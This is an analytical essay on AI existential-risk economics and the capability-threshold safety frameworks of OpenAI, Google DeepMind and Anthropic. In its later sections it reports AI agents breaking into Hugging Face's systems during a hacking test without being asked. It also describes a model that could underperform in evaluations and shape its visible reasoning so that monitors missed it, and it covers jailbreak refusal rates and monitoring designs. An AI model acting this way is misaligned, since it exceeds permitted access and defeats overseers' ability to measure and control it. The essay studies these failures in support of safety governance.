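In the models described so far, the danger comes from being at a given level of technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. Nuclear arsenals pose state risk because somebody might launch them in any year that they exist. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level. Before the first nuclear test, some physicists worried that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, as Aschenbrenner recounts in *Securing posterity* (Works in Progress). The world ran that risk once, and delaying the test by a decade would not by itself have reduced the risk.

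To allow for transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, each step carries the same risk however fast people take it, but if ζ is greater than 1, faster steps carry more risk. The invented example from the start of this section shows how much this matters if its eight years stand for eight levels of technology, each lasting a year at normal speed, and the danger ends after the last one.

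| Source of the danger | Half speed (16 years) | Normal speed (8 years) | Double speed (4 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being at each level | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| Each step, equally risky at any speed (ζ = 1) | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Each step, riskier when hurried (ζ = 2) | 12% | 22% | 40% |

The argument for speed in the top row depends on the world becoming safe after the eighth level. If the world instead stays at that level, with its rate of 12.8 percent, doubling the speed only brings it to the most dangerous level sooner, and the chance of catastrophe within the original eight years is 47 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this, but answer that a world that never becomes safe will eventually suffer a catastrophe at any speed, so people who care about the very long run lose nothing by hurrying. People who care mainly about the coming decades could still lose a lot.

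They make the same argument against standing still. Returning the world to 1924 might lower the hazard rate for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and repeating them enough times would probably end in disaster. However, the gain from going faster is small in their simulation, where jumping ten years ahead today raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

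Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case in which the result reverses because protective policies and tools improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on other technology. If technology grows slowly enough, the cumulative hazard stays finite and humanity may survive. If technology speeds up but the protections don't, the cumulative hazard becomes infinite. Their favourable result therefore assumes that all technology speeds up together, vaccines as well as pathogen engineering.

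With transition risk, they find no general answer. Faster progress looks better if a planner responds to it with more safety spending, and once that spending is under way, faster progress can reduce total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. This result depends partly on the assumption that one safety measure covers many experiments at once, which they consider fair for monitoring wastewater for new diseases but not for protective equipment that every laboratory needs.

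Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write in the abstract of the December 2025 version that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Growth above that rate would increase risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, quotes a passage from the new version saying that the risk-minimising rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM concludes that caution should guide the direction of technology rather than slow it down. The quoted passage doesn't establish this, because a risk-minimising rate above zero can still be lower than the current rate.

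### Applying the distinction to AI

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses both kinds of risk to study a slowdown at an AI developer. Slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves the risk of each step unchanged, so it lowers the total risk only if the extra time produces enough safety research. Suppose that, in the invented example, ζ = 1 and half of the danger at normal speed comes from the levels and half from the steps. Going at half speed then raises the total risk from 22 to 32 percent. If safety work in the extra time also halves every rate, the total falls to 17 percent.

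Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. He takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimates that this period would last 18 months at full speed and, in a worked example, puts the chance of permanently losing control at 75 percent. Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both to cap the hazard rate at close to 1 percent a month and to limit the delay to 12 months so that a rival doesn't overtake.

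Without safety research, the last model's hazard rate would be about 57 times the ceiling. Bringing it down to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings. Under Gan's fitted numbers, each halving takes 2.9 months if the developer devotes all its computing power to safety, so the full reduction takes about 17 of the 30 months that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. He stresses that nobody has measured this productivity.

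The split between the two kinds of risk is just as uncertain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a value for it. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), whether slower research raises or lowers total risk depends on the hazard functions and the productivity of safety research, not on preferences. People with the same values can therefore disagree about a pause because they expect different results from the extra months.

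### One planner and many rivals

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner chooses safety spending for everyone. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft by Aschenbrenner, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that states can spend on war and dangerous technology however rich they are, because they fear falling behind or being conquered. The same could apply to AI developers. A developer that slows down to do safety work bears the whole burden, while its rivals share the benefit and may take its customers.

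Later work considers this objection. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk that the Kuznets curve describes. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers who must divide resources between speed and safety, and finds that the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as technical factors.

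Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy can weaken or overturn their result, and cite work arguing that present policy is far from the best available. They reply that the policy failure must be severe and lasting to do this. If governments will eventually weigh safety against consumption sensibly, growth makes this happen sooner. They add that the paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since strict regulation is one of the main ways growth lowers risk in the model. For AI, their reply holds only if strict regulation comes before dangerous systems, but the model treats technology as a single quantity that grows by a steady 2 percent a year.

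David Thorstad, who gave by far the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, criticised an earlier draft. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he objected that the draft made consumption the source of danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. He also doubted that more work on safety would be enough to contain those risks, and that people would behave as the model recommends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model withstands his criticism. It makes technology the source of danger, which deals with his first objection, but the effectiveness of safety work is still an assumption.

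### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some discoveries might be dangerous at any level of wealth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning broadly beneficial, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* states his hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

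Part of that condition is that states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of Bostrom's article, also gives his threshold for devastation, which is far below extinction. It is met if at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or if global GDP falls by more than half and stays that low for over a decade.

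Bostrom's best-known illustration is "easy nukes", a world in which anyone could build a nuclear weapon from common materials. If even one person in a million wanted to use one, a rich city would be about as exposed as a poor one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula rules out this case, because it doesn't allow a level of technology at which giving up more consumption barely lowers the hazard rate. They could answer that the consumption given up in their model covers bans as well as spending, so a rich society might pay for the policing and global governance that Bostrom has in mind. But governments would need to have these in place before anyone discovers the dangerous technology, and wealth alone doesn't make them cooperate.

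### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that AI brings both fast growth and a risk of extinction, and asks how long a society should keep using it. In the simplest version of his model, consumption grows by 10 percent a year while AI is in use, and each year of use carries a 1 percent chance that everyone dies. Society can stop using AI at any time, keep its gains and face no further risk.

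If another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of losing everything, it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones assumes this ratio starts at about six, so society should begin using AI. The ratio rises as people get richer, and society should stop using AI when it reaches ten. How soon that happens depends on γ.

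| γ | Consumption when society should stop | Years of using AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times the starting level | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.6 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 2.4 | 2% |

If γ is 1, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for becoming 55 times richer, but if γ is 2, it should stop after less than five years. The results differ so much because γ determines whether there is a limit to how good consumption can make life. There is no limit when γ is 1. When γ is 2, even unlimited consumption would raise the value of a year of life by only a sixth, which would not justify a one-time risk of extinction above about 14 percent.

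The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2 percent instead of 1, society should use AI only while a year of life is worth less than five times a year's consumption. A year of life is already worth six times a year's consumption at the start, so the best choice is not to begin, whatever γ is. Doubling the yearly risk therefore cuts the best period of use in the first row of the table from 40 years to none.

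Jones also considers AI that lowers ordinary death rates. Such a benefit can justify more risk, because additional years of life don't lose value the way additional consumption does. As an invented example, suppose AI would double everyone's remaining life from 40 years to 80. Someone who counted only people alive today and valued every year of life equally would accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate extinction. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept far less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from living at all.

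The simplest version compares AI with an economy that doesn't grow. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary and extension of the paper, Houlden shows that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks, since people would become richer anyway. He also examines pausing before deployment. In August 2025 he reported an error in that calculation. With the corrected code, a pause is the best choice in some cases where it originally was not.

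### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, society chooses between using AI and stopping. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) lets society pay to make AI safer. He considers the risk that somebody uses AI to design an extremely lethal virus that takes weeks to cause symptoms, and the risk that a superintelligent system itself wipes people out.

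He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. This is more than a year's GDP per person, or about 5 percent of GDP a year if spread over two decades. By the same reasoning, avoiding the Covid risk was worth $30,000 per person, but the country gave up less than $4,000 per person, so the Covid response is a cautious benchmark.

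Spending 5 percent may be unwise even if people are willing to pay it, because the money might not remove the risk. Jones's full model therefore weighs how large the risk is, how much of it spending can remove, and how much people value survival compared with consumption. In most of the cases he considers, he finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified, even with no weight on future generations.

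The best amount to spend on reducing the risk depends heavily on the assumptions. *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investor's newsletter, reports a main result of about four times US government spending on defence. If the risk is half as large, the figure is 8.3 percent of GDP a year. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, it is 5.9 percent. Counting future generations raises the main result to 29.5 percent. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

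Even the low end is far above what people deliberately spend on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of about $100 million worldwide in 2020, while 1 percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion. They consider the estimate much too low for their purposes, since it leaves out income lost to regulation and many measures that also guard against smaller disasters. It is also unclear how much a sudden increase in spending would help. Jones has to assume how much each extra dollar lowers the risk, which Gan says nobody has measured.

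## Capability thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A company that has just trained a new model has to decide whether to release it and what protections to add before anyone has measured how much safety work reduces the danger. The largest developers base these decisions on capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* each describe levels of ability that could make a model dangerous and set out what the company must do when a model reaches one.

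Setting up a threshold takes four steps. The developer first chooses a threat model, such as a small group that wants to release a virus but lacks the skill to make one. It then describes the AI ability that would make the threat possible, such as coaching people with basic training through making a known pathogen. Next, it builds tests for that ability. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to the release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Finally, the developer decides which safeguards each result requires. A model below the threshold can be released with ordinary safeguards, while a model above it needs stronger ones before release, or even before further training.

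The tests need to measure the most a model can do. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens would fail a test of its knowledge about them no matter how much it knew, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best tools available. Even then, the company treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists this kind of thorough testing as a shared feature, along with set times for testing and conditions for halting development.

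Whoever sets the threshold needs test results, but also has to judge how many attackers there are and how well society could defend itself.

### OpenAI's framework, from four levels to two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version, graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each area of risk. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk. The company checked whether its safeguards worked by rerunning the capability tests on the model with them in place.

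In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI calls this way of checking safeguards flawed. One likely problem is that a model can refuse every test question and still answer a cleverly worded request. OpenAI now measures the ability without safeguards first, then assesses each safeguard separately. It also dropped the low and medium levels, which it says played no practical part in running the framework.

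OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary of the changes, explains the two remaining levels. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These thresholds are far above the 50 people and one billion dollars in California's law.

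OpenAI's framework tracks three areas of capability and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards are also required during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because a model that can break into well-protected systems could do so from inside the company. The table below paraphrases the thresholds. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and an exploit is a way of using a flaw to attack a system.

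| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or, when connected to equipment, makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds zero-days of all severity levels and builds working exploits for them in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
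| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

OpenAI tracks an area only if its risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
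- Measurable: OpenAI has tests, or can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the threat model ends in harm above the stated level.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with existing tools (such as those of 2021) and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

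The fourth criterion tests for uplift against a fixed baseline. If the baseline were whatever is currently available, a dangerous ability would stop counting as uplift once rival chatbots offered it too.

Several dangers fall short of the criteria, and OpenAI studies five of them as "research categories" without setting thresholds. These include the ability to carry out long attacks without direction, to survive and spread without human help, and to underperform deliberately in tests (sandbagging). Nuclear and radiological weapons are also in this group, partly because OpenAI can't fully study them without classified information. OpenAI removed persuasion, which the first version tracked, from the framework.

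Reaching a preset test score doesn't automatically mean that a model has crossed a threshold. The results go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, which weighs all the evidence and can ask for deeper studies such as laboratory trials. A second report covers the safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model acting on its own. OpenAI says this pair of reports parallels Anthropic's policy. The group then advises whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, which a committee of the board can review and the board can reverse.

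OpenAI gives no number for "sufficiently". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on a blog that follows developers' safety policies, praises the new version's clearer structure. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI may lower its requirements if it has rigorously confirmed that a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This rule is narrower than Fortune's description, which says OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if another developer had already released a similar one.

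OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm once the same ability is available elsewhere. In the virus example, if one open-weight model already gives every group full help, a second adds almost nothing. But every later developer could truthfully make the same argument, and nobody would have a reason to be careful. Standards fall more slowly if a developer must keep stronger safeguards than its rival's, but they can still fall after each careless release.

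### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had not concluded that Astra had reached that level, but it took precautions in case it had. It tightened security around the model, monitored all of its work as an agent and paused any internal activity with it that didn't meet the new rules. It also said that government agencies and outside safety organisations would test the model.

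On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to write exploits for known flaws, and Astra scored 100 percent. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded in running its own code on much more of its attempts than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days in the process.

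Experts also directed Astra at a browser and an operating system that had been hardened with extra protections. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

This is good evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. It is harder to judge whether it can do so in "many" critical systems, as the threshold requires, because OpenAI's announcement describes a few successes but doesn't give the number of systems tried. But if OpenAI applied the label too soon, it erred on the side of caution, because the label brings extra duties.

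Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The document does not set out that standard, since its example safeguards are for High models. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

In practice, OpenAI stopped part of its model development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, four days before it classified Astra as Critical. Smaller-scale work continued in the meantime under stricter controls.

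OpenAI could argue that the security requirements it drew up in August were the missing standard, and that it let work resume only where it met them. A critic could reply that the company wrote the standard after it had the model and then judged its own compliance. Both descriptions fit the published facts, which is a weakness of a rule that halts work without specifying when it can resume.

The second cause of the pause was a breach in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing open models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Astra was not involved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI believes the safeguards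 on its released products at the time would have prevented the attack, but they were not running in the research environment where the failure occurred.

OpenAI's new monitoring checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more reliably and to stay within limits on what it may do.

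| Test, without the full production safeguards in the second row | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses forbidden hacking requests that use tricks to get around its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tries to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard hacking task | 56% | 0% |

The first row concerns misuse, and 8.5 percent of the requests still got through. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with that chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59 percent of the time. A high refusal rate therefore can't establish by itself that the risk is small enough. The 59 percent figure isn't an estimate of Astra's risk, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other defences behind the refusals, including separate classifiers and closer checks on risky accounts. The second row concerns propensity, which matters as much as the capability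 result because the Hugging Face agents did something nobody had asked for.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But the company found Astra harder to monitor. The model has more control over the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and when testers told it to, it could underperform in evaluations without being caught. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol.

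The finding about underperformance is a problem for any framework based on tests, because a model that could hide an ability whenever it had reason to could score below a threshold indefinitely. Under Version 2, evaluators are supposed to overcome the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on the ability, but they can do so only if they know the model is sandbagging.

OpenAI initially limits Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and plans to extend them to more defenders later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company admits that the limits will also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix flaws in their own systems. Setting a threshold too low therefore harms safety as well as business.

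In its 18 August post, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Constantin calls this a rewrite. No new version seems to have appeared by mid-November, and OpenAI's September announcements still use version 2's definition of Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a rule that a model must pass a safety review before each move from research to internal use and then to release. The review takes place whether or not anyone believes the model has crossed a threshold.

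### Google DeepMind's two kinds of level

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation measures. Although OpenAI also has a level called Critical, DeepMind's definition is closer to OpenAI's two levels combined than to Critical alone, because it doesn't require a new kind of threat.

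When a model reaches a relevant capability level, DeepMind conducts a safety case review before releasing it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given use. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, DeepMind also wants this review before large-scale internal use. DeepMind expects developers to build such models into their own research, where a misaligned model could act without direction and make itself harder to change or shut down.

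In April 2026, DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas to help it spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. OpenAI has no equivalent lower tier, although it starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. A lower tier is useful when capabilities jump between tests, because a developer that looks only for the highest level may find that a model has reached it before safeguards exist.

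The two companies have moved in opposite directions on persuasion. In September 2025, DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, covering models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI had removed persuasion five months earlier, arguing that it doesn't fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies must come from society as a whole. It still restricts the use of its products in political campaigns and investigates influence operations.

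The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to respond but denies that this gets OpenAI "off the hook". He points to the Critical threshold in the framework's first version, which described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief. A model with that ability could presumably persuade a laboratory worker or bank employee to help with one of the attacks OpenAI does track. DeepMind's decision also suggests that a developer can write a threshold for manipulation, though how well tests can measure it is a separate question.

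Company insiders make the decisions at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, which compares developers' policies, quotes DeepMind's rule that corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

### Deriving a capability threshold from a limit on risk

OpenAI wants the remaining risk "sufficiently" minimised and DeepMind wants it at manageable levels, but neither phrase includes a number. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that developers should say how much risk is too much. For example, a limit might cap how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. They recommend using such limits to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds when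 deciding about a particular model.

The derivation could work like this in the invented virus example, where ten groups a year have a combined chance of a release of about 1 percent without a model. If a regulator lets a model add at most half a percentage point, the average group's chance of success can rise from about 0.1 percent to about 0.15 percent. The model can be more capable within that limit if safeguards keep more of the groups from using it.

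| Share of groups that safeguards stop | Highest acceptable chance of success with the model's full help | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1% | 11 times |
| 50% | 0.20% | 2 times |
| None (open weights) | 0.15% | 1.5 times |

The model in the original example, which raised a group's chances tenfold, passes if the developer keeps it behind good safeguards and fails badly in the other two rows. A single capability threshold for all three cases would be far too strict for the guarded service or far too loose for the open weights.

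The risk also depends on the number of attackers. If news of the model drew in five more groups, the yearly chance with the guarded service would rise from 1.4 to 2.2 percent, and the model would exceed the limit even though its test scores had not changed.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they directly address what people care about. Risk thresholds can also be used to compare a virus with a cyberattack, and to set one, someone has to state a value judgement that a capability threshold leaves hidden. The main argument against them is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. A developer can run a trial to see how much a model helps novices in a laboratory, but it can't count the groups that want to make a virus. A company that wanted to release a model could also choose optimistic values for the unknown inputs and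 declare that the risk was within the limit.

This is why Koessler and colleagues would let capability thresholds guide most decisions for now. They think risk estimates should play a more direct part if they become more reliable, and that regulators should ultimately set the limits. Their compromise can't remove the uncertainty, since a capability threshold derived from a poor risk estimate is just as poor. But it records the assumptions behind the threshold, so people can revise it when an assumption turns out to be wrong.

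### What the EU code requires and how developers score

The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for the main large-scale risks it names. A developer must base the tiers on what a model can do, and may also use the model's propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must then explain how it uses the tiers and a safety margin to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and may go ahead with development and release only if it is.

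The code does not set an acceptable level of risk. Each developer proposes and justifies its own tiers, so a company can follow the code using only capability thresholds, but it must explicitly connect them to a decision about acceptable risk.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document to show how the company meets the EU code and California's law. The document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and it explains that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI therefore again assesses manipulation for regulators, but still leaves it out of the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach.

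In December 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Simeon Campos and Henry Papadatos assessed twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible.

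The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Stelling and colleagues found that almost all the companies failed to set numerical limits on risk, specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development, or have a systematic way to look for unknown risks.

The criteria favour numerical methods, which suit industries with long accident records better than they suit AI, so some of the low scores may reflect the state of the science. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company could reach 52 percent by adopting the best practices already present across the twelve frameworks. Missing science can't explain the gap between 35 and 52 percent, because other developers had already written those practices down. The scores apply to written policies as of 2025, and a company may do more or less than it has written.

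### Dangers without a threshold

The failure to look for unknown risks reflects a limit of the whole approach, because a threshold covers only dangers that somebody has named and can test for. OpenAI explicitly requires a tracked risk to be measurable, but a danger can be serious even if nobody has a test for it. It also requires the harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, which tends to leave out damage that builds up slowly, such as a gradual loss of human control over important institutions.

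A threshold for severe harm can also miss warnings below it. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less than hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it showed that a model would attack outside systems without being told to. OpenAI's thresholds are based on capability, and its framework covers such behaviour mainly in the assessment of safeguards. OpenAI learned this from an accident, in a setting where it had not thought full monitoring necessary.

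OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention proportionate to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with smaller harms. Its research categories let it work on dangers it cannot yet measure. Flynn and colleagues likewise say that DeepMind narrowed its definitions to the threats that need the most rigorous treatment. They add that its wider assessments include a systematic search for risks, which partly answers the objection. The narrow scope also has a practical reason, since a capability threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model reaches it.

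To get around the problem, Anthropic now also tries to judge the overall risk from its models, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes shared limits based on perplexity, a general measure of capability, alongside other tests. A general measure could show that a model had become much more capable in ways nobody had thought to test, but not which harms had become possible.

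## Anthropic's risk reports: from capabilities to overall risk

Anthropic also began with thresholds. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Level 2 covered the models of that time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave attackers little practical help. Level 3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Each level required stronger security and stricter controls on use than the one below. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

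The company has since dropped that promise. Its main safety document is now a periodic Risk Report, in which it gives a reasoned judgement of how much danger its models pose together. That judgement depends partly on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

### How the policy changed

Anthropic had trouble following the first version of the policy exactly. Its log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists lapses from the first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. A more serious problem involved the policy's safety margin, which was meant to ensure that tests gave warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic found that it couldn't confidently predict how abilities would grow over a sixfold increase in scale, and it relied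 on observation and rough predictions instead.

Version 2, from October 2024, separated a model's abilities from the safeguards they require. Capability thresholds now described the abilities, and the AI Safety Levels became names for sets of safeguards. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split its AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

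Two months later, Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it came the same month the company first released a model with Level 3 safeguards. A developer that writes its own standard can make such a change just before the standard applies.

The lower research threshold, AI R&D-4, was the hardest to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". A model can pass every test of junior research tasks and still be unable to do a junior researcher's job, which includes noticing that a task is the wrong one. Once the tests no longer distinguish between models, the company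 has to ask its staff what they think. Anthropic therefore promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold.

Version 3.0 followed two weeks later, on 24 February 2026. It introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports covering all of Anthropic's deployed models. It also dropped the promise to pause, partly because the thresholds were ambiguous. Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue without strong safeguards, the careless ones may lead the field, and the world could be less safe than if nobody had paused.

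Critics objected to both the broken promise and its replacement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. He treats the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can revise, not as a set of commitments. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who also complains that version 3 abandons the commitment to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered Calvin with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying its powerful Mythos model.

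In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, as every company is. The old promise was valuable because it let outsiders know in advance what Anthropic would do when pausing was expensive, and a record of good decisions can't fully replace that. But a promise that takes effect at an ambiguous threshold may never take effect, because the company can keep concluding that its latest model falls just short of it. How much the critics lost depends on whether Anthropic would ever have declared the threshold crossed and paused.

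### Safety cases as a form of argument

A Risk Report resembles a safety case. Google DeepMind reviews safety cases before releasing some models, and operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. The operator argues for a top-level claim, such as that a plant is safe enough to run, by breaking it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The burden of proof is on the operator, so a regulator who finds a flaw in the argument doesn't have to show that the plant is dangerous.

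In a safety case for an AI model, the developer might argue that the model is unable to cause the harm, that it has no propensity to cause it, or that safeguards would stop it if it tried. The argument from inability is the simplest because it holds whatever the model's aims are, but it fails as models improve. The developer must then rely more on evidence about propensity and safeguards, which is harder to get. A capability threshold marks roughly where the argument from inability stops working, while a safety case must also include the argument that replaces it.

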